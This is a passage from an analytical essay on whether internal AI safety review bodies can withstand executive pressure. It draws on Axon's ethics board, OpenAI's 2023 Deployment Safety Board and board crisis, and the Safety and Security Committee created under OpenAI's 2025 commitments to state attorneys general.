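# Can an internal review body with veto power resist commercial pressure from the executives who fund it?

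## What a veto inside a company depends on

Some companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have a review body, which is a committee, office or named person that must examine certain decisions, such as the release of a new model, before they take effect. Some review bodies can only give advice, while others can veto a decision. The executives who run the company are the people most likely to want a release, and they usually control the budget that pays for the reviewers and their staff. Aircraft makers and banks had versions of this arrangement long before AI companies did, and their experience is part of the evidence on whether such a veto can withstand pressure from executives.

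### An advisory board at Axon

The US company Axon Enterprise makes the Taser electric-shock weapon and is the country's largest producer of police body cameras. In 2018 it set up an ethics board of outside experts to advise it on AI products for the police. The board had no veto. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) says the board's purpose was to guide the company, "not to formally approve particular products". Axon picked the initial members and paid each of them $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings. It also gave $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University School of Law that staffed the board. Axon made the board a set of written promises, called operating principles, including one to discuss with the board, before launch, any product that raised ethical concerns.

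In June 2019 the members concluded that facial recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. They asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching, which identifies a person by comparing a face with a database. Axon agreed, given the state of the technology at the time, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board*, a short history of the board. Axon had told the members that none of its staff were then working on putting face matching into a product, so it gave up a possible future product but no current sales. Members who later resigned also credited the board with the withdrawal of a new software tool that collected data from social media sites, a decision that may have cost the company more.

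The board faced a harder test with ION, Axon's project to build a Taser that police could mount on a drone or a robot. Axon told the board about it in 2021. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the members spent over a year on the project. They considered only the use they found most persuasive, in which police fly the drone towards an armed person whom an officer might otherwise shoot. They drafted safeguards, including a lock that prevents firing until a supervisor has confirmed that the use of force is lawful. They then voted eight to four against Axon running even a pilot with every safeguard in place.

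Less than three weeks later, on 2 June 2022, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to station in schools and public places to stop mass shootings. A gunman had just attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas. The board had not yet explained its vote to Axon. It had not evaluated this new use, and Axon had not asked it to. Barry Friedman, a law professor and former chair of the board, said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had begged the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without the consultation that the operating principles required.

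Nine members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but that the company had now bypassed its commitment to consult them. Friedman and colleagues count nine resignations out of twelve members. Some later accounts give nine of eleven, probably because the board had eleven members when it published its 2019 report. Twelve is the better figure because an eight-to-four vote needs twelve people.

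Axon paused the drone project the same day. In *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, Balsamo (2022) reported Smith as saying that he had wanted to start a public conversation and thought it unfortunate that members had left before the company could address their technical questions. The public walkout coincided with the pause that the board's vote had failed to produce, but the press had also begun to criticise the plan, and nobody can separate the two effects. The members could also resign only once. The board disbanded soon afterwards, and Axon later bought a maker of military drones, as The Markup reported.

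Axon also returned to facial recognition. On 3 December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras with the feature switched on. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes the force as the first in the world to test it. Up to 50 officers wore the cameras. They received no alerts, and trained colleagues were to check possible matches later. The watch lists held about 7,000 people, according to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado. In that story, Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and said that the technology had become much more accurate. Friedman replied that Axon should disclose the evaluations behind that claim.

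Axon's 2019 commitment depended on the state of the technology, so the company did not break it here. But the board had planned to reconsider the question itself once the software performed better, and by 2025 the board no longer existed.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a position paper mainly about military uses of AI research, that ethics review needs the power to refuse. Without it, they argue, an organisation can treat its deliberation as a substitute for changing its decision. In their toy model, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce in a chain of n actors is α^(n−1)/n, where α is the chance that each further actor coordinates with the rest. With their default values (six actors, α = 0.95), the share is about 13%. They set it at 100% when there is a veto.

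That 100% is an assumption, and it is the weak point of the argument. A written right to refuse gives a reviewer full control only if the refusal reaches the people who would carry out the launch and they obey it. In *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us*, an article on the dispute, Smith wrote that if the board had "governing rights over the company", Axon would have to appoint more people with "pro-public safety views", and that this would undermine the reason for having an advisory board. He noted that the former police chiefs on the board had supported the drone proposal. If other executives think as he does, a company that grants a veto will also choose members less likely to use it.

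### The chain above the reviewers, and four protections

The review body, which approves or refuses proposed launches, is typically at the bottom of a chain of authority. Some companies have a governance council above it, a standing committee that sets the review rules or hears disputes, though its name varies. Next comes the executive team. At the top is the board of directors, which is legally responsible for the company and can appoint and dismiss the chief executive.

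A product manager who disagrees with a refusal takes the dispute to the council, and then to the chief executive. If the chief executive has the last word, the reviewers can overrule product managers but only advise the chief executive. If the dispute goes on to the directors, the reviewers still depend partly on the executive team, because directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from its managers. It therefore matters a good deal whether reviewers can speak to directors without an executive in the room.

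Four of the many safeguards proposed for AI review boards directly affect what executives can do to a reviewer who refuses approval.

A veto's strength depends partly on the reporting line, which determines who reviewers answer to and who judges their work. If a head of safety answers to the executive in charge of products, the executive who writes the head of safety's annual appraisal is also the one whose launch the head of safety may have to stop. Reporting to the board of directors removes that conflict, provided the directors have the time and knowledge to appraise the work.

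Removal protection is a rule that limits who may dismiss a reviewer, and on what grounds. It is meant to prevent dismissal over the content of a decision. Few companies would give that as their reason. They would cite poor performance or a reorganisation, so somebody outside the executive team needs to judge whether the stated reason is the true one. The rule must also cover abolition of the post, because executives could otherwise remove a reviewer by eliminating the job.

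Pay can influence reviewers even if nobody threatens them. A reviewer whose bonus depends on revenue, or who holds many of the company's shares, loses money by refusing a profitable launch. Axon paid its reviewers at most $15,000 a year, which is probably too little to sway many people with careers elsewhere. A full-time reviewer on a technology company's salary has more money at stake.

The last protection is a budget, separate from the reviewers' pay, that the executives cannot cut. A body whose members have secure, well-paid jobs can still lack the engineers or computing time to test a product. The directors might fix the budget for several years or place the money in a separate legal entity.

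None of the four can replace the others. A reviewer who cannot be fired still cannot refuse a product over problems they had no staff to investigate, and a large staff is of little use to a reviewer who expects to be fired for refusing.

### How a veto fails without an override

An override, in which someone higher up decides to go ahead despite a refusal, leaves a trace because two people made conflicting decisions. Most other ways to get past a review body leave much less of a trace, and several require no bad intent.

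A veto depends partly on who decides what must be reviewed and when, because the simplest way to avoid one is not to submit the decision. Axon never submitted its drone plan for schools to its ethics board for evaluation, so a veto over submitted products would not have applied to it. Smith argued that the drone was still an idea and that the board would have its say later. This defence is weak because the operating principles also promised the board a discussion when Axon was *considering* a technology with substantial ethical risks, but only Axon had the power to settle the point.

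A decision can also reach reviewers late. In 2019, the Axon AI Ethics Board complained that in one notable case it had learned about a product's development very close to the meeting to discuss it. The members saw no ill intent, and Axon responded by sending briefings in advance. The board wanted early notice because once a design is far along, changes become too expensive for the company to accept. The privacy regulator in Edmonton, an outside reviewer, received the police's assessment of a facial-recognition trial on 2 December 2025, only a day before the cameras went live. According to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*, the regulator warned that it had not approved the trial, and the police answered that they had to submit the assessment but did not need permission.

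Missing facts do similar damage, and reviewers find them harder to notice. Members of Axon's ethics board wrote in 2019 that the company had never failed to answer a request for information. That is good evidence that Axon cooperated, but only on the questions the members knew to ask.

The scope of the review is another weak point. In the drone case, the members sensibly narrowed the review themselves, with Axon's agreement, because a concrete pilot is easier to judge than an abstract idea. But as a result, a year of work and the final vote dealt with one use of the drone by police officers, while the company announced a different use. Executives who set a review's scope can create the same gap on purpose.

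Executives can get around a veto by changing the standard that reviewers apply. Suppose a company's rules forbid the release of any model that scores above a certain level on a test of dangerous capabilities. If executives raise that level a week before the launch, the reviewers can apply the rule honestly and approve the model without anyone overruling them. A veto is therefore worth little without some control over changes to the standard.

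A veto also depends on the body's capacity to review. The Axon board held two full meetings a year, and its members admitted they could not vet every product or update the company brought to market. Such a body has to choose what to examine, and the rest goes through unreviewed. If the rules count silence after a deadline as approval, an understaffed body approves by default whatever it cannot review in time.

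Executives who appoint reviewers can also change the body's membership without dismissing anyone, by waiting for a term to end and choosing a more agreeable successor. Reviewers may also stop refusing. A reviewer who has seen two refusals have no effect has good reason to save their influence for a later case, and may hold back again when that case arrives.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. They ask when a person with the right to decide loses control to someone who knows more but lacks that right.

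In their model, a superior has the right to choose among several projects, and a subordinate can recommend one. Some projects are bad enough that a person who cannot tell them apart would rather do nothing than pick at random. Both people can put effort into learning about the projects, and the superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior learns the facts, they pick the project they prefer. Otherwise, they accept an informed subordinate's recommendation, provided the two share enough interests. The subordinate therefore makes the real choice with probability (1 − E) × e, even though the right to choose belongs to the superior.

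A reviewer with a veto has formal authority over a launch, but the executives who propose it know more about it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reviewer can establish the facts independently in 20% of cases and the executives know them in 90%. The executives' recommendation then decides the launches where they know the facts and the reviewer doesn't, which is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If more staff and better access raise the reviewer's 20% to 60%, that share falls to 36%, even though the reviewer's written powers haven't changed. This is the theoretical case for a protected budget and early access to information.

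A reviewer could refuse everything they cannot check. That removes the executives' advantage from withholding facts, but it also blocks many harmless launches and gives the executives a fair complaint to take to the directors. A more serious mismatch between the model and a company with an internal veto is that Aghion and Tirole's subordinate cannot dismiss the superior, whereas executives may well be able to dismiss the reviewer. The veto's strength then depends on what each side stands to lose as well as on who has the information.

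### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the executives gain V from a launch that the reviewers have refused. They can override the refusal. If the override becomes known, it costs them C, which might consist of lost customers, departing staff or action by a regulator. The probability that it becomes known is q. Executives who care only about the expected result override when

V > q × C.

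Suppose V is $200 million and C is $1 billion. If q is 0.1, the expected cost of an override is $100 million, and the executives go ahead. If q is 0.8, the expected cost is $800 million, and they accept the refusal. The expected cost equals V when q is 0.2.

The value of q depends partly on what reviewers may say, and to whom. Axon's board members had signed non-disclosure agreements that covered products in development but let them discuss anything the company had made public. Axon's announcement of the drone plan therefore freed them to criticise it. If the company had kept developing the drone without announcing it, the same nine people could have resigned but could have told the public very little about why.

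The executives may collect their share of V as a bonus within the year, while much of C falls on shareholders or on their successors. If they bear only a fifth of the $1 billion, C is $200 million to them, and they override at any q below 1. In that case, publicity alone does not protect the veto. A rule that forces the company to publish every override raises q only for overrides, so it may push executives towards giving reviewers papers late or keeping decisions from them entirely.

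The reviewer faces a matching calculation. Let B be the value that the reviewer places on stopping the launch, in dollars, and p the probability that a refusal stands. Let L be the cost to the reviewer of losing the job, and r the probability that refusing leads to that loss. The reviewer refuses when

p × B > r × L.

If losing the job would cost a reviewer $600,000 and a refusal carries a 30% risk of dismissal, the expected loss from refusing is $180,000. If refusals stand nine times out of ten, the reviewer will refuse when stopping the launch is worth more than $200,000 to them. If refusals stand only one time in ten, that threshold rises to $1.8 million. Protection that cuts the risk of dismissal from 30% to 3% lowers it to $180,000, even if refusals still stand only one time in ten. Some reviewers also value having their objection on file, whatever happens next, so their threshold is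 lower.

A veto works only if reviewers refuse when they have an objection and executives accept the refusal. The first condition depends on the second, because reviewers are less likely to refuse if they expect to be overridden. Where executives usually accept refusals, even cautious reviewers almost always refuse when they object. Where executives usually override them, most reviewers eventually stop refusing. The company's records then show no refusals and no overrides, just like those of a company whose reviewers had nothing to object to.

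## OpenAI in 2023: the release board and the directors who dismissed the chief executive

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had two bodies in 2023 with more power on paper than Axon's ethics board, which could only advise. The Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with its investor Microsoft, had to approve certain releases of AI models. The directors of the nonprofit that controlled the business could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. They did so on 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back four days later.

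Much of the evidence about both bodies comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a competitor, xAI, had sued in 2024. He accused Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). His lawyers used testimony from former directors and executives to attack Altman's credibility. OpenAI answered that Musk mainly wanted to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

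The witnesses testified under oath, but several had interests of their own. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, were defending a decision that had ended with their resignations. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, now runs an AI start-up.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft's participation gave the Deployment Safety Board some protection, since OpenAI's executives presumably could not abolish the board or replace Microsoft's members on their own. But Microsoft also wanted OpenAI's models for its own products, so both companies stood to gain from a quick approval. Little is publicly known about who represented either company. More is known about three occasions when, according to former directors and executives, a release went ahead without the safety board's approval or Altman misdescribed what it had approved or needed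 to review.

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then the company's newest model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to the article *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The reviewers may not have reached the other two yet, rather than refused them, and Altman may have made an honest mistake. Either way, the directors believed for a time that two features had passed a safety review when they had not. They had heard about the reviewers' decisions from the executive whose products were under review. If the reviewers had reported directly to the directors, the error would probably not have lasted long.

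According to the same article, Microsoft, one of the two companies that ran the joint board, tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, and Altman failed to tell the directors. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the episode among the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman, and calls it a deployment, not a test. The distinction matters because a company can easily persuade itself that a limited test is not a release. A rule on releases has to specify how many users, or what kind of users, turn a test into a release.

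The third dispute was about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, and two people testified about it. Murati said in a recorded deposition that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed to go before the Deployment Safety Board, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. McCauley named the model in her own deposition. According to a press report carried by Sarkari Forms, she testified that Altman was dishonest about the launch and wrongly cited OpenAI's legal department.

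Murati's account deserves more weight than McCauley's. Murati was a senior executive, whereas a part-time director would have learned of such a conversation from others. She also wanted Altman to keep his job, so she had less reason than the former directors to make him look dishonest.

If the two women are right, Altman could bypass the reviewers without overruling them, because he only needed colleagues to believe that the model was outside the reviewers' remit. In a large company, most people who are told that the lawyers have already settled a matter will accept it without checking. An easy remedy is a written ruling on whether a release needs review, sent to the reviewers as well as the executives.

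Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Molo asked David Schizer, Musk's expert witness on nonprofit organisations, to assume these facts and say what they would mean. Schizer, who was not testifying about what had happened, replied that a board cannot accept such conduct, even if the model later proved harmless, Piedmont Exedra reported.

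OpenAI's public answers have mostly been general. When Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, OpenAI responded to PYMNTS's request for comment by pointing to a prepared statement. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers got Rosie Campbell, a former employee who testified about safety, to agree that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI handled safety better than Musk's xAI, according to TechCrunch. That comparison has no bearing on what Altman told Murati. The evidence for the three incidents therefore comes largely from people who had lost confidence in Altman, though the incidents do form a consistent pattern. In none of them did the joint board openly refuse and then get overridden.

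### The directors' power and their sources of information

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. In 2019 it needed far more money for research, so it created a for-profit business that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. The nonprofit's directors kept control, and the mission was supposed to come before investors' profits (*因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？*, 2026, a retelling of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* by the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志). OpenAI's investors could not vote out directors who damaged the business, although large investors in an ordinary company usually can.

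By late 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were executives. The other three were outsiders: Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Neuron Makers, an unsigned online history, notes that Quora sold a chatbot product that competed with OpenAI's, so D'Angelo also had a commercial interest. Dismissing Altman took four votes, so the three outsiders needed Sutskever's.

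The directors had the right to judge the chief executive but depended on him for much of what they knew. Toner said that they learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* also gives Altman's reply that the company had thought of ChatGPT as a modest research preview and had discussed its release plans with the board. Both accounts could be true, since directors can know that a chatbot is planned without hearing that it will go live that week.

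They were also surprised to find that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, so OpenAI's own investors would not share its profits. Altman said he did not benefit from it, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. If so, the arrangement may have done the directors little financial harm, but it gave them another reason to doubt what he had told them. Toner told the Swiss broadcaster SRF, in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, that the board had not received the information it needed to do its job, and that the job was impossible without trust in the chief executive.

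The directors got better information from Altman's subordinates. Sutskever testified that he had been weighing his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year. Murati told directors of her own doubts, and she, Sutskever and Toner began to document what Altman did. According to *OpenAI #16*, thezvi's commentary on a New Yorker investigation, Sutskever collected about seventy pages of internal Slack messages and sent them to fellow directors as disappearing messages because he feared Altman.

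In Aghion and Tirole's model, this raised the directors' chance of establishing the facts for themselves. But the evidence came from people whose careers depended on the man they were reporting, so the directors could not easily publish it without exposing these sources. In the days after the dismissal, the whole company was asking to see it.

### From the dismissal to the return

The directors voted on Thursday 16 November, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. At noon the next day, Altman joined a video call from a Las Vegas hotel, and Sutskever told him he was fired. The Chinese magazine reports that, in Hao's account, Altman asked how he could help.

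The directors had left Brockman out of the call. They removed him as chairman but expected him to stay on as president, and he resigned that day, as Fortune (2023) reported. They made Murati interim chief executive. In their public statement, they said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. Staff were later told in an internal memo that the decision was not a response to "malfeasance", according to *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. Employees who knew nothing of the directors' evidence could then rule out the most obvious reason for a sudden dismissal, but had little else to explain it.

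Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". He has said he was ready to accept the decision until others began to fight it. The New Yorker reports that his phone records show him on calls for more than twelve hours a day. When the directors pressed him on one call to admit to a pattern of deception, he reportedly answered that he could not change his personality. Altman does not remember saying this but does not deny it.

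Murati had given the directors some of their reasons for dismissing Altman, yet she testified that she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed board members for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Fortune (2026) reported from the trial that Altman texted her during those days to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad". She soon began working for his return. The directors then replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shear asked them for their reasons before he started, and afterwards wrote that they had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety".

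Microsoft, OpenAI's most important business partner, knew little more than the staff did about why the board had dismissed Altman. On the Sunday morning, two days after the dismissal, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed colleagues "our best understanding of what was going on". Scott thought that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman over several issues. The email became a trial exhibit, and *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces part of it.

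Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and the employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept that offer, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of Murati's interview at a Bloomberg conference. The signatories wanted Altman to return and the directors to leave. In Hao's account, Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal and announced it to Altman, also signed.

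The employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a sale OpenAI had been arranging in which they could turn some of their shares into cash. According to Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her into resigning by invoking the directors' fiduciary duty, their legal duty to act in the organisation's interests. That argument is weaker for a nonprofit than for an ordinary company, because the directors owed the duty to a mission as well as to a business. But a part-time director who hears it from a lawyer while the company seems to be falling apart may not feel able to rely on that distinction.

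On 21 November, four days after dismissing Altman, the directors agreed to his return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Altman later regained his seat.

### What the lawyers found

The new board hired an outside law firm, WilmerHale, to review the affair. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between Altman and the directors, according to 24 Канал's *Удар від своїх*, a Ukrainian account of three businessmen who lost their posts. They found that the directors had acted hastily and had not let Altman answer the complaints against him. The directors had been entitled to dismiss him, but the lawyers thought his conduct had not required it. The new board also set up its own safety committee in 2024.

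The finding that the directors acted within their rights is the more convincing one, because it did not help a board that had taken Altman back. The finding that his conduct did not require dismissal suited that board, and it establishes less than it may seem to. Very little that a chief executive does, short of a serious crime, obliges directors to dismiss him. They usually have to judge whether they can still work with him, and a breakdown of trust is a common reason to decide they can't.

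Two of the directors' complaints about Altman concerned safety reviews. They said he had misdescribed the joint board's approvals and had not told them about the test in India. Toner said soon after the dismissal that it was about trust, not AI safety, and Shear's statement is consistent with hers. But directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety reviews have a safety problem, even if they do not disagree with him about any particular model.

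At the trial, McCauley testified to a "culture of lying and culture of deceit" that had spread from Altman to other leaders. Murati said that he had set executives against one another and undermined her in her job. Their testimony makes it harder to believe that the directors acted on a whim or on the fears of one unhappy scientist, though it doesn't show that the dismissal was wise. It also doesn't explain why two people who knew so much of the case against Altman signed the letter demanding his return.

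### Money or bad preparation

One explanation is that commercial interests defeated a lawful decision. Toner and McCauley took roughly this view in an article for the Economist in May 2024. They argued that OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" could not keep the company aligned with the public good without regulation, as Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) reported. They also stood by the dismissal, writing that senior leaders had come to the board with "grave concerns" (quoted by BGR). Directors who lost have an obvious reason to blame the structure rather than their own performance, but the facts give them some support. OpenAI's most valuable asset was its staff, and Microsoft could hire nearly all of them, so the directors risked being left in charge of a nonprofit with almost no employees.

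Employees' wish to protect their shares probably doesn't fully explain their support for Altman. When an interviewer asked him in November 2026 what he had done right, he credited the support to having gathered people who believed in the same mission, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). He is not a neutral judge of why people were loyal to him. He had chosen not to hold shares in OpenAI in 2023, which he now calls a mistake because it confused people. The share sale therefore gave his employees a more direct motive than it gave him.

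Campbell gave a different reason at the trial. She said she had understood that Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI from disintegrating. Murati also testified that she had backed him because she thought the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. People could act on that fear without liking the chief executive or caring much about money.

A small example with invented numbers shows how such a fear can spread. Suppose an employee values working at an intact OpenAI without Altman at 100, following most of her colleagues to Microsoft at 80, and staying behind in an emptied OpenAI at 20. Let s be the probability that most of her colleagues leave. Staying is then worth

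100 × (1 − s) + 20 × s = 100 − 80s.

This falls below 80 once s exceeds 0.25. An employee who would rather keep the company and lose Altman should therefore leave if she sees more than a one-in-four chance that the others will go. Signing is a smaller commitment than resigning, so people may sign when they think that chance is lower, and each new signature raises everyone else's estimate of it. The more than 700 signatures are good evidence that employees expected one another to leave, but weaker evidence that 700 people thought the directors had been wrong about Altman.

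Plenty of evidence also supports the other explanation, that the directors lost because they prepared the decision badly and then failed to explain it. They appointed Murati interim chief executive although she had not committed to supporting the dismissal. They published a single vague accusation and were reluctant to add to it when employees asked. They did not give Microsoft an account that its senior executives could repeat to one another or to customers. Toner said in her deposition that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind was blowing without realising that she was the one who would decide it. The remark also reflects badly on the directors, who could have found out where Murati stood before they appointed her.

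The directors lost support for more reasons than their failure to explain the dismissal. Murati and Sutskever had supplied much of the evidence, so they already knew what Altman had done, yet both signed the letter. By then they cared more about the likely collapse of the company than about the complaints, and a better press release would not have removed that danger.

However, a better explanation on the Friday might have limited the danger. In the example above, the employees' choice depends on what they expect others to do, and those expectations formed over a weekend when Altman was on the phone for most of the day and the directors said almost nothing. If Murati had told the staff on the first afternoon that she had raised some of the concerns herself and would stay to run the company, fewer people might have expected a mass departure. That might not have been enough, because Microsoft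 could still have offered the jobs and the employees would still have worried about their shares.

Altman's power also partly explains why the directors prepared his dismissal so badly. They could have consulted Microsoft and sounded out senior staff. They could also have given Altman a chance to respond, and the WilmerHale lawyers faulted them for not doing so. But any of these conversations might have alerted him before the vote, and he knew the employees and investors far better than they did. The directors feared him enough to share evidence in disappearing messages, so it would have been hard for them to prepare his dismissal openly. They could still have drafted a better public statement in secret.

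Most plausibly, commercial dependence made the dismissal reversible, and the directors' mistakes made the reversal much faster and more likely. The directors' legal authority was never in serious doubt. The reversal is discouraging for a reviewer on a body like the Deployment Safety Board, because an appeal to the directors is useful only to the extent that they can keep their decisions in force. An executive has less to fear from misleading the directors if he knows they cannot dismiss him without losing the staff.

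Toner said on The Verge's podcast Decoder in November 2026 that of course she would vote the same way again, and that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She added that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, and argued for different structures that involve more people with more perspectives. That argument does not depend on whether she was right about Altman. But OpenAI already had a structure meant to limit its chief executive, and hundreds of people with their own perspectives helped undo the board's decision. Involving more people would strengthen a board only if some of them had reasons to support it and the means to keep the company running while they did.

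## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, 2024 to 2026

The OpenAI board that took over after Altman's return formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. It began as an advisory group with Altman as a member. By the end of 2025 it could stop a release, and OpenAI had promised two state attorneys general that the committee would keep that power. The committee is formally stronger than the Deployment Safety Board of 2023, but most of the public evidence of how it has used its power is a few sentences of testimony by its chair.

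### From advice to a power to delay

The directors created the committee on 28 May 2024 and gave it 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board, but no power to stop anything. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five senior employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and safety systems. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, became a member in June. Six of the ten members therefore worked for the company, including Altman, its chief executive.

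The employees on the committee knew the models far better than any outside director could, which is a good reason to include them. But they worked under Altman, and he was helping to assess safeguards on his own company's launches.

On 16 September 2024, OpenAI announced changes to the committee's membership and powers. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as the new chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman and the employees were no longer members. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases, and it would approve the framework that set the criteria for a launch. It also gained the authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

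The words "along with the full board" could mean either that the four members had the power to delay a release themselves or that they needed the agreement of the other directors, who included Altman. The board's resolution of 15 September 2024 presumably settles the point, but OpenAI has not published it.

The new committee relies on company leaders for its briefings, much as the 2023 directors relied on Altman. OpenAI promised it regular contact with the safety and security teams, but that contact helps only if their members feel able to contradict what executives tell the committee.

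### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The change would make it easier to raise capital, but the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities and had to accept the plan. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It dropped that idea after both officials intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

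In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for commitments. The more detailed version of these commitments is in the memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General's Office (2025), which covers both the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about it. Axon's ethics board, by contrast, had only the company's written promises, and when Axon bypassed the board, its members could do little except resign.

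Under paragraph 8, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide a safety or security matter. This is stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation, which requires directors to weigh both. It should protect a director who votes for an expensive delay from complaints that they neglected shareholders.

The rule is less strict than it looks, because the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. An executive can argue that a delay would harm humanity by letting a less careful competitor get ahead. The argument may be right, but it also lets the executive support the launch that shareholders want without mentioning money. The rule also applies to directors, while employees make most of the daily decisions about how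 to test a model.

Paragraph 9 keeps the committee inside the Foundation and gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The details are in a contract between the Foundation and the company. OpenAI must show the Attorney General that contract and any important amendment, but has not published the contract. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has also never publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company needs the committee's approval to test a dangerous model internally or only to release it.

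Under paragraph 10, the chair must be a director of the Foundation and may not be a director of the company, though he can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety. This access should keep executives from telling the company's directors one thing and the chair another. It doesn't help when executives tell the directors nothing, as Toner said happened before the launch of ChatGPT.

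The committee's veto comes from paragraph 11, which lets it require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model falls below the company's own risk thresholds. Executives therefore cannot get a model past the committee just by raising a threshold.

The Foundation must tell the Attorney General in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. The memorandum sets no minimum notice period for this, though it requires 21 days' notice for some other changes, such as a change of control of the company. Paragraph 11 does not require OpenAI to report a refusal or a dispute over one, so Bonta's office might not learn that executives had ignored the committee.

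Paragraph 12, a general promise to keep reducing risks to teenagers, adds nothing to the committee's powers. Paragraph 13 is more useful because it requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other support that it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company cannot end this arrangement without the Foundation's written consent.

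That is unusually good protection for a reviewer's resources, but it works only if the Foundation's board insists on support, which the executives then cannot lawfully refuse. Any employees the company lends to the committee also still work for the company, and their managers will presumably still decide their promotions. An engineer who spends three months finding faults in a colleague's model may later have to ask that colleague's boss for a job.

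### Who can appoint, remove and pay the members

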